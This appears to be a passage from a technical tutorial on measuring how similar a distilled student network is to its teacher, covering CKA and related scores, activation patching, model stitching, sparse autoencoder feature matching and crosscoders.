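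Text poses another difficulty because it has no pixels from which to build $K^0$. A researcher could use token embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer), but the result would depend on which model's embeddings they chose. Comparing the teacher with an untrained network of the student's shape avoids this choice. Davari and colleagues made a similar comparison among three image networks: one trained normally, one trained on random labels, and one untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters in those layers looked completely different and simple classifiers trained on the layers showed that they weren't equally useful.

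### Do the measures track changes in function?

The examples so far show that a measure can fail, but they don't show which measure fails least. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, which has 768 units, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to label film reviews as positive or negative. With all the components, the classifier was 80% accurate. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained with different random seeds.

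| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change is detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA changed detectably. This happened because CKA weights directions by their variance.

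CKA did better on specificity. Ding and colleagues compared layers across two BERT models that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any layer of its own model. CKA distinguished corresponding layers from distant ones much more clearly, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

They then turned these tests into a benchmark. In each part, they chose the most accurate network as a reference and measured how far the others were from it in accuracy and in representation. The score is the rank correlation between the two distances, which is 1 if the two orderings of the networks match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

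| What varied between the language models | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
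| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent, but its average of 0.580 was only slightly above CKA's 0.557 and PWCCA's 0.544. All three nearly failed on the last two rows. These rows resemble a concern in distillation, where two networks do equally well on ordinary inputs but one fails on an unusual kind. The benchmark doesn't include distilled students or networks of different widths, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

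Later papers differ on how similar we should expect networks that perform equally well to be internally. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no spare units, a linear match at the final layer implies linear matches at all earlier layers. The choice of measure would then hardly matter, but the proof doesn't cover networks with spare units.

Umar and Laio found that similarity depends heavily on the training data. In their simplest experiment, pairs of identical students learned from the same teacher, each on its own noisy examples. If the noise is as strong as the signal, their formula gives a correlation between the two students' representations of 0.17 when there are half as many examples as input dimensions, 0 when the numbers are equal, and 0.5 when there are twice as many examples. More training data can therefore make students less alike before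 it makes them more alike. They also found that higher similarity didn't necessarily go with better performance on new data, including in larger networks.

All these scores are also limited because they depend only on the activations at the chosen layers, not on what the rest of the network does with them. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two classifiers with the same hidden layers but no labels in common have an RSA score of 1, and that SVCCA and CKA have the same limitation. For example, if one classifier named only animals and the other only vehicles, comparing their hidden layers would show no difference.

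### GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for this kind of failure in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student initialized by copying every other layer of GPT-2. The student still writes fluently, but it predicts text less well than its teacher. On simple stories, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) is 17.55, compared with 11.54 for GPT-2.

Debiased CKA averaged 0.92 when layers were paired by relative depth. The average is high partly because the early layers scored almost exactly 1, while the late layers averaged 0.79. Pairing layers by number instead lowered the late-layer average to 0.31. The main text gives 0.79 and 0.31 as scores for the student's last layer, but the appendix lists them as averages over the late layers, with individual scores as low as 0.66 and 0.17.

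The researchers then tested two abilities that earlier work had traced to specific parts of GPT-2. In the first test, the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and has to choose the next name, which is the indirect object, Anna. GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time, and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%. Since guessing would give 50%, the student was biased towards the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it might favour the name that appears twice, but they didn't test this.

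In the second test, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student was nearly as accurate as the teacher (87.3% compared with 94.0%). It gave the valid years a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for the teacher. The paper reports the ratio of these two probabilities, 87.7%, as recovered performance.

#### Did a head move from layer 9 to layer 4?

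Transformers contain attention heads, components that each copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 helps compare the two years. Faumi and Sumanathilaka estimated how much each component contributed directly to the final answer. The largest contributions came from around layer 9 in the teacher and layer 4 in the student. Head 1 of the student's layer 4 also attended to the same tokens as the teacher's head, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the comparison from layer 9 to layer 4.

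The evidence suggests that this head does the same job, but it is incomplete because the researchers didn't intervene on the head. Similar attention isn't enough to show that two heads do the same job. In the researchers' name test, one student head had an attention correlation of 0.78 with a teacher head that selects the right name, but the student head didn't favour the indirect object.

The head may also never have moved. The student's layer 4 began as a copy of a layer in the upper half of GPT-2. If that was layer 9, the student had the head from the start and distillation only preserved it. This would also explain why both heads are numbered 1 within their layers. Examining the student's weights before distillation would show whether the head was already there.

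The same copying makes the name test harder to interpret. The researchers list 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 and describe the 19 in layers 6 to 11 as absent from the student. They intervened on the student heads with the same layer and head numbers as the other seven and found almost no effect. But if the student's layers 4 and 5 were copied from much later layers of the teacher, the heads in those layers may not correspond to the teacher heads with the same numbers.

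#### The teacher's sparse autoencoder on the student

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also applied sparse autoencoders trained on the teacher, GPT-2, to the activations of the student, DistilGPT-2. If the student represents inputs with the same feature directions, the teacher's dictionary should describe the student's activations well. They measured feature survival, which is how strongly each feature's activity correlated across the two models.

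| Teacher layer, student layer | Feature survival | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.339 | 0.989 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0002 | 0.184 |
| 3, 3 | 0.169 | 0.887 |
| 6, 3 | 0.527 | 0.927 |
| 5, 5 | 0.086 | 0.655 |
| 11, 5 | 0.529 | 0.927 |

With layers paired by relative depth, feature survival was much higher in the middle and at the end of the student, though the surviving features were only about half as strong in the student as in the teacher. At the start, almost no features survived because the researchers paired the student's first layer with the teacher's second. For CKA, they had paired the two first layers, which scored almost 1. The two methods therefore probably seem to contradict each other in the early layers because they were applied to different pairs of layers.

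This test is stricter than CKA because it requires features to point in the same directions in both models. That is reasonable here, since the student has the same width as the teacher and started from the teacher's weights. But a student could rotate its whole representation without losing any information, and the test would still show that few features survived. The teacher's dictionary also has no entries for features that only the student has.

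#### What the study can't tell us

The study doesn't prove that CKA missed the loss of the name-choosing ability. The CKA scores come from averages over all the tokens of simple stories, while both tests use short prompts and depend on the prediction after the last token. CKA on the last token of the name prompts might have been much lower.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also did not test a six-layer model trained without a teacher. Such a model might fail the name test too, in which case the cause would be the lack of depth rather than distillation. They suggest that an ability survives if its steps fit into the student's layers, which is plausible, but they tested only two abilities in one pair of models.

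The inconsistent rounding of the layer pairs also adds some uncertainty. The safest conclusion is that a high average CKA on general text didn't guarantee that the student had kept a particular skill.

### Output agreement, ablation and patching

The simplest functional check is to compare the two models' outputs on each input. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often they agree, because two models that each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly may give the same answer on anywhere from 80% to 100% of them. In the name test, GPT-2's accuracy was 94.8% and DistilGPT-2's was 35.2%, so they preferred the same name on at most 40.4% of the prompts. For language models with a shared vocabulary, comparing the full output probabilities reveals smaller differences. The inputs should include difficult and unusual cases.

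Ablation means removing part of a network and measuring how the output changes. In their earlier study of wide and deep image networks, Nguyen and colleagues deleted residual blocks one by one. Accuracy barely changed while they deleted blocks from the bright square in the heatmap, which confirmed that some of these very similar layers contributed little.

To compare a student with its teacher, a researcher can remove the same feature or corresponding heads from both and check whether the same answers change. Replacing an activation with its average is usually better than replacing it with zero, because a zero may be so unusual that it disrupts later layers for reasons unrelated to what the component does. A small effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, because another part of the network may compensate. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads take over when the main name-selecting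 heads are removed.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input instead of removing it. In the test with years, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as the one with the year 1732, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which the information about the year is different, and record how much probability it gives to the years that were valid for the clean prompt.
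3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its saved output from the clean run.
4. Divide the resulting gain in probability by the total difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A result of 0 means that the head restored nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole difference.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched two early heads that read the first year. The scores were 0.61 and 0.56 in the teacher and 0.52 and 0.47 in the student, so these heads seem to play a similar role in both models. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the researchers divided both models' gains by the same total difference of 0.547, although each model should have its own. Patching head 1 of the student's layer 4 in the same way would most directly test the claim that it took over the comparison.

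Patching shows only what a component does on the chosen pair of prompts. If the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one in several ways, it is also unclear which difference the component responds to.

### Model stitching

To patch a student's activations into its teacher, researchers need a map between the two sets of units. Model stitching trains one. In the running example, a researcher could stitch the 1.5B student to the 7B teacher in this way:

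1. Run the student up to block 14 and take its 1536 activations for each token.
2. Use a linear map to turn them into 3584 activations, the width of the teacher.
3. Feed these into block 15 of the teacher and run the rest of the teacher as usual.
4. Train only the map and keep the weights of both models fixed.
5. Compare the combined model's performance on new texts with that of the complete teacher.

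Stitching uses a linear map to feed the activations of a student layer into the teacher's later blocks. If the combined model performs nearly as well as the teacher, the student layer contains the information those blocks need, in a form that a linear map can recover. CKA doesn't test this, and unlike stitching, it is affected by high-variance directions that have no effect on the output.

However, stitching can make two networks look more alike than they are. In the four-input example, the student has a and b and the teacher has a and c. If the teacher's later layers use only a on the tested inputs, the stitched model works perfectly even though the student lacks c. It would fail on inputs where c matters.

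The map can also hide differences between the networks. Suppose again that the student has memorised the multiplication table and the teacher multiplies digit by digit. Once the student has the product, the map can learn to turn each product into activations that make the teacher output it. The stitched model then gives the right answers, although the two networks reach them by different methods. The map in the running example has about 5.5 million weights, so it can learn a great deal during training, especially if the task is easy.

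One control is to stitch an untrained network with the student's architecture to the same teacher. Any success must then come from the map, the input and the teacher's later layers. Another is to train the map to predict the teacher's activations instead of the right answers, which makes the map less likely to learn the task itself.

Stitching can also fail for reasons unrelated to the student. The stitching map may not have converged in training, or the teacher's later blocks may be very sensitive to small errors. Stitching the teacher to a copy of itself with the same kind of map shows how much performance the procedure loses even when the representations are identical.

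### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Many consecutive layers have a CKA near 1 | A few inputs with very large activations | Recompute without the most extreme rows; delete layers and measure accuracy |
| CKA is low, but the outputs agree | A group of inputs lies far from the rest in one network, or some directions have a different scale | Plot the largest principal components; try linear regression or nearest neighbours |
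| CKA is near 1 between the starting and distilled student, but their behaviour differs | CKA responds weakly to small changes | Subtract the activations; patch them from one student into the other |
| Early layers look alike in every pair of networks | Similarity between the inputs | Compare with an untrained network; subtract the input table |
| CKA stays high after accuracy has fallen | The lost information was in directions with low variance | Use Procrustes distance or PWCCA as well; train a classifier on the layer |
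| The average score is high, but the student fails a task | Averages over layers or tokens, or unsuitable inputs | Score individual layers on the task's own prompts, at the token that matters |
| The last layer looks similar with one pairing and different with another | The student has fewer layers than the teacher | Score every student layer against every teacher layer |
| A student head attends to the same tokens as a teacher head | The same function, copied weights, or only similar attention | Patch or remove the head; examine the student before distillation |
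| Stitching works with almost any layer | The map has learned the task | Stitch an untrained network; train the map to predict activations |
| Stitching fails, but other measures are high | Poor training of the map, or sensitive later layers | Stitch the teacher to a copy of itself |

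## Matching individual features between two models

Feature matching produces a list of features found in both models, only in the teacher, or only in the student. The list can show which properties of the input the teacher represents and the student doesn't, which a single score such as a CKA of 0.8 can't. Some features will be missing from the list because neither model's dictionary contains them.

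The "only" entries are the hardest to trust. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model differ in many of the features they learn, so the student can have a feature that its dictionary lacks.

### Correlating feature activations

With separately trained SAEs, the usual procedure is:

1. Train one SAE on a layer of the teacher and another on a layer of the student.
2. Run both models on the same tokens and record how active each feature is on each token.
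3. Compute the correlation between every teacher feature and every student feature.
4. Pair each feature with a partner.
5. Keep the pairs whose correlation is above a threshold and count all other features as unmatched.

Only the tokens have to correspond, so the two layers can differ in width and the two dictionaries in size.

There are two common ways to choose partners in step 4. Suppose student feature 1 correlates at 0.90 with teacher feature 1 and at 0.85 with teacher feature 2, while student feature 2 correlates with them at 0.80 and 0.10. A many-to-one matching gives each student feature its best partner, so both get teacher feature 1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Here it pairs student feature 1 with teacher feature 2 and student feature 2 with teacher feature 1, for a total of 1.65. The other one-to-one matching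 has a total of 1.00.

The choice of matching method hardly matters for dictionaries trained on the same model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two methods gave nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978. The choice can matter more for a teacher and student if several features in one model correspond to a single feature in the other.

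### Chance correlations among rare features

For each teacher feature, we take the highest of tens of thousands of correlations, which can be high by chance. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) matched dictionaries of 32,768 features using 30,000 tokens. The table shows what to expect with this many features and tokens if the features are unrelated and binary, and all fire on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

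| Tokens on which each feature fires | Best correlation by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 in 66% of cases |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.13 in 55% of cases, otherwise 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.03 |

The first row follows from a short calculation. Two features that each fire once have a 1 in 30,000 chance of firing on the same token. With 32,768 candidates, the chance of at least one perfect match is $1-(1-1/30{,}000)^{32{,}768}\approx0.66$.

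The third row is close to a real case, one of the dictionaries that Lan and colleagues used for the small language model Pythia-70m. It keeps 16 features active on each token, so an average feature fires on about 15 of the 30,000 tokens. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs with a correlation below 0.1, but a feature this rare would pass that threshold by chance more often than not. They also required the two features to share a keyword among their five most activating tokens, which probably removed many of these chance matches.

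A shuffled baseline gives a better threshold. The search for the best correlation has to be repeated after each shuffle of whole texts, as with the best score in a grid of layers. Rare and common features need separate thresholds because the chance level depends so much on how often a feature fires. It also helps to choose the pairs on half of the texts and keep only those that still correlate on the other half. More data lowers the chance level. With 3 million tokens, the best chance correlation for an average feature in this example would be below 0.01.

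### Comparing feature directions

If two dictionaries describe the same activation space, we can compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity without computing correlations. This works for two SAEs trained on one model, and reasonably well for a distilled student and its starting student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka could apply the teacher's SAE to DistilGPT-2 for the same reason. Chance matches are not a concern, because among 32,768 random directions in 1536 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of only about 0.11, far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

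When the widths differ, as in the running example, the cosine isn't defined. Even with equal widths, a low cosine might only mean that one model's space is a rotation of the other's.

A learned linear map lets us compare feature directions from two models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) train a map from the smaller model's activations $h_A$ to the larger model's activations $h_B$, $h_B\approx h_AP_{\uparrow}+b_{\uparrow}$, and a second map, with parameters $P_{\downarrow}$ and $b_{\downarrow}$, in the opposite direction. The loss also penalises any difference between an activation and the result of passing it through both maps. To transfer a feature with direction $v$, they compute $vP_{\uparrow}$, leaving out the offset $b_{\uparrow}$ because it shifts all activations by the same amount. We can then compare $vP_{\uparrow}$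 with the directions in the larger model's dictionary.

The maps can also carry a whole dictionary from the smaller model to the larger one. Mapping the larger model's activations down, applying the smaller model's SAE and mapping the result back up is equivalent to using a single new SAE with

$$W'_{\text{enc}}=P_{\downarrow}W_{\text{enc}},\qquad W'_{\text{dec}}=W_{\text{dec}}P_{\uparrow},$$

where activations are row vectors and the biases change accordingly. In the running example, the features of a dictionary transferred from student to teacher would span at most 1536 of the teacher's 3584 dimensions. In the opposite direction, the map has to collapse at least 2048 dimensions, so different teacher features can end up with the same direction in the student.

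A feature can also fail to transfer because the map is poor. Chen and colleagues tested their maps by stitching the models together. Stitching GPT-2 small (prediction loss 3.07) to GPT-2 medium (2.77) gave a loss of 3.08, about as good as the small model alone. But stitching Gemma-2-2B (2.52) to Gemma-2-9B (2.36) gave 3.28, worse than either model alone. A failed transfer between the two Gemma models is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than one between the two GPT-2 models.

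For the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues also examined which kinds of features transferred. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed features that fired on every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic, such as one for animals. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. These models were not a teacher and its student, but if the same is true of distillation, the teacher features missing from a smaller student would mostly be specialised ones.

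### Two dictionaries of the same model disagree

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features.

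If we trained separate dictionaries on a teacher and a perfect copy of it, 58% of the teacher's features could therefore seem to be missing from the copy. We can't dismiss all of these as noise, because Paulo and Belrose found that many of the unshared features had clear interpretations. The unshared fraction fell only slowly as they trained more SAEs. With nine, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight.

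How much SAEs from different runs disagree depends on how they are built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the runs and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. These SAEs kept the 64 most active features on each token. An older design, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features, had almost no unstable features, but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for the SAEs that kept 64 features).

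Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features matter less individually. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same space in every run. We would expect this if several features lay in one plane and each SAE represented the same information in that plane with a different set of directions.

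Researchers should train several dictionaries on each model before claiming that a student lacks a feature. If a feature reappears in 75% of the teacher's dictionaries, there is about a 1.6% chance that three independent dictionaries trained on an identical student would all miss it. The chance rises to 12.5% for a feature that reappears in only half of the teacher's dictionaries, so stable teacher features are the best candidates for such claims.

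Researchers can also fit a linear regression to predict the teacher feature's activation from the student's raw activations, then test it on unseen texts. If the predictions are accurate, the student's activations contain the information and only its dictionary lacks the feature.

Starting one dictionary from the other can help the two agree, but it complicates a comparison because some of the agreement would come from the shared starting point. Chen and colleagues used this method to save computation. An SAE that started from a transferred dictionary reached about 90% explained variance on the larger model with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from random weights. Its features also stayed closer to where they started.

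### Splitting and unequal dictionary sizes

Two models can represent the same property with different numbers of features. For example, a teacher's dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while the student's has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. This is called feature splitting, and it lowers the correlations between individual features even if no information is missing.

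Suppose a teacher feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and $k$ student features divide those tokens equally among themselves. If all the features are either on or off, each student feature's correlation with the teacher feature is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac1k\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p/k}}\approx\frac1{\sqrt k}$$

when $p$ is small. A split into two gives 0.71 and a split into three gives 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first and reject the second. The sum of the student features, however, correlates perfectly with the teacher feature in both cases. Before counting a teacher feature as unmatched, we should therefore check whether a sum of a few student features predicts it.

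When a teacher feature splits into several student features, one-to-one matching pairs it with only one of them, so the others wrongly appear specific to the student. Many-to-one matching can pair all of them with the teacher feature if the similarity threshold is low enough. The matching has to be done in both directions because either model's dictionary may have the more specific features.

Differences in width make this problem worse. If we give both models in the running example about 21 features per unit, the student's dictionary has 32,768 features and the teacher's has about 76,500. At least 57% of the teacher's features would then have no one-to-one partner, however similar the models were. Dictionaries of equal size avoid this, but the teacher's may have to describe more properties with the same number of features. Trying both is useful, as is reporting matches as a share of the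 smaller dictionary. Lan and colleagues varied dictionary sizes and saw no clear trend in their scores, but they did not test for splitting.

Optimal transport is a compromise between the two kinds of matching. It gives every feature a fixed amount of weight and can spread that weight over several partners, but it is hard to choose how much spreading to allow. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), matching a dictionary with itself put all the weight on each feature's own copy at the strictest setting, but only 21% at the loosest.

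### From matched pairs to universal sparse autoencoders

Lan and colleagues tested whether features relate to one another in similar ways in different models. They paired features by correlation and removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, as well as pairs that had a feature in common. They applied SVCCA to the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, with one row per feature instead of one per input. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random.

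The score describes only the pairs that survived the filtering, typically about 20% of them, so it doesn't mean that 70% of the features matched. The quality of the SAEs also has a large effect on the score. When Lan and colleagues compared SAEs with different random seeds on the same layers of Pythia-70m, the average score was only 0.376. They had trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia dictionaries. Weak SAEs can therefore make one model look less similar to itself than two different models look to each other.

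Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid matching after training by learning one list of features for several models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500 is the same feature for all of them. At each training step, the method picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and uses the resulting features to reconstruct the activations of every model. (Crosscoders, the subject of the next section, also have separate decoders but combine all the models' activations when encoding.)

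Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE with 6,144 features on three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). To find shared features, they counted how often each feature fired when they encoded each model's activations. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of these firings and $M$ is the number of models, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

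A feature that fires equally often for all three models scores 1, one that fires equally often for only two scores 0.63, and one that fires for a single model scores 0. More than 1,000 features scored 1, and a second group scored around 0.6. Some of the few features specific to DINOv2 responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point.

The researchers also counted how often a feature fired in all three models on the same part of an image, since a feature can fire equally often in each model but on different images. Averaged over features, this happened in 27% of DINOv2's firings, 33% of ViT's and 34% of SigLIP's. The features that contributed most to the reconstructions fired in all three models together more often.

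Only 23% to 38% of the universal features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in an SAE trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that universal training finds features that separate training may miss. But separately trained SAEs also differ from each other, and this comparison used random vectors as its baseline. Comparing each model's SAE with a second one trained from another seed would show how much of the difference comes from universal training. The method may also overlook features specific to one model, because a feature reduces the loss more if it helps reconstruct all the models' activations.

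### What a match shows and what an intervention adds

A high correlation shows that two features are active on the same tokens, but they may have different effects in their models. Suppose the teacher and the student each have a feature that fires on "Wait" in a line of reasoning. Even if the correlation between the two features is 1, the teacher's feature might make it more likely to recheck a calculation, while the student's might only make a comma more likely.

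Ablation can show whether two matched features have the same effect. The researcher subtracts each feature's contribution on the tokens where it fires and compares how the two models' output probabilities change. Repeating the test with unmatched features that fire about as often shows how much agreement to expect by chance.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such an output test alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. In its experiments on DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses a related check for features from different layers of one model, replacing features with their matches and measuring the change in prediction loss.

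Researchers can also strengthen a feature instead of removing it. Jiralerspong and Bricken transfer a feature from one model to another with a linear map, steer each model along its own direction for the feature, and have a language model rate the similarity of their responses from 1 to 5. They subtract the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score, so a feature with completely different effects in the two models scores 5. A high score could mean that the second model lacks the feature or that the map failed to transfer it, so it helps to check first that the map works well on features known to be shared.

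A feature's effects in the two models can also match only partly. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that makes a later attention head attend more to the first token, which largely switches the head off. After they transferred the feature to GPT-2 medium, it still had this effect, but it also had the opposite effect, which they could not explain.

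## Training and reading a crosscoder

Like a universal SAE, a crosscoder learns one list of features for several models, so the models' features don't need to be matched afterwards. The lengths of a feature's decoder directions in the two models suggest whether both models have the feature or only one does. However, the original training method makes many shared features look specific to one model, so any feature that looks specific to one model needs testing.

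### One list of features, two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 for comparing either layers or models. To compare two models, A and B, the method works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same text and record a pair of activation vectors, $a^A$ and $a^B$, for every token.
2. Multiply each vector by its own encoder matrix, add the results, and apply ReLU. This gives one list of feature activations, $f$, for both models.
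3. Rebuild each model's vector from $f$, using a separate decoder for each model.
4. Add up the squared reconstruction errors of the two models.
5. Add a sparsity penalty, and adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce the total.

In symbols, with $m$ standing for A or B,

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W^A_{\text{enc}}a^A+W^B_{\text{enc}}a^B+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat a^m=W^m_{\text{dec}}f+b^m_{\text{dec}},$$

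$$\text{loss}=\sum_m\lVert a^m-\hat a^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right).$$

Here $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the decoder directions of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, so it grows with the size of the feature activations and not just with how many are nonzero.

Training a crosscoder is almost the same as joining the two vectors end to end and training an ordinary SAE on the result. The two models therefore don't need to have the same width. In the running example, the joined vector would have $1536+3584=5120$ entries.

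A crosscoder differs from an ordinary SAE in its penalty, which uses the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths instead of the length of the joined vector. Suppose a feature's two decoder vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1. The joined length is 1.005, and deleting the shorter vector would reduce it by only 0.005. The sum is 1.1, and deleting the shorter vector would reduce it by 0.1, or 20 times as much. Adding the lengths therefore pushes weak vectors to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features specific to one model don't appear when the penalty uses the joined length.

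### The relative decoder norm

The relative decoder norm is one model's share of the two lengths:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only B has it, and a value near 0 that only A has it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on both Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms formed three clear groups, one of shared features and one for each model, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to it. The two decoder directions were closely aligned for almost all the shared features, but unrelated or even opposed for a few thousand, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret.

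Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between shared and specific features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its relative norm is below 0.05 or above 0.95. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses 0.3 and 0.7. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different measure, which divides the difference between the lengths by the larger length:

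$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert-\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^A\rVert,\lVert d_i^B\rVert)}\right).$$

Their cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 correspond to relative norms of 0.17 and 0.83.

| Cut-offs for specific features, as relative norms | How many times longer one direction must be |
|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.17 and 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.3 |

Counts of specific features are therefore not directly comparable across papers. It is better to publish the full distribution of relative norms than the counts alone.

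### How a shared feature can look specific

Minder and colleagues describe two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. In the examples below, A is the starting student and B is the distilled student.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature contributes 0.5 to the starting student's activations and 1.0 to the distilled student's whenever it is active, and $\lambda=1$. Its true relative norm is $1/1.5=0.67$, so most researchers would not call it specific. But reconstructing a contribution of size $c$ as $p$ costs $(c-p)^2+p$:

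| Model | Reconstruct it fully | Reconstruct half of it | Leave it out | Best reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student, $c=0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Distilled student, $c=1.0$ | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Training deletes the feature from the starting student's decoder and keeps half of it in the distilled student's decoder. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks as if distillation created it.

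The second is *latent decoupling* ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). Suppose a feature has the same unit-length direction in both students. It is active in both on the same 80 tokens, in only the starting student on 10 others, and in only the distilled student on another 10. The clearest description has three features, one for the shared tokens and one for each student's extra tokens. But the crosscoder can also use just two, one for all 90 tokens in the starting student and one for all 90 in the distilled student.

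| Description | Sparsity penalty, divided by $\lambda$ | Feature activations, counted over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Three features | $80\times2+10+10=180$ | $80+10+10=100$ |
| Two features | $90+90=180$ | $90+90=180$ |

Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have the same L1 penalty, but the second uses fewer dictionary entries. In the second description, the feature labelled as specific to the distilled student is actually specific to it on only 10 of the feature's 90 tokens.

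### Latent scaling

To find such errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature that looks specific to B and test whether it also helps explain A's activations. They multiply the feature's contribution to B by a number $\beta$ and choose the value that fits A best:

$$\beta^A=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\lVert\beta f_i(x)\,d_i^B-a^A(x)\rVert^2=\frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i^B\cdot a^A(x)\bigr)}{\lVert d_i^B\rVert^2\sum_x f_i(x)^2}.$$

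They compute $\beta^B$ in the same way from B's activations and take the ratio $\nu=\beta^A/\beta^B$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to B, and one near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

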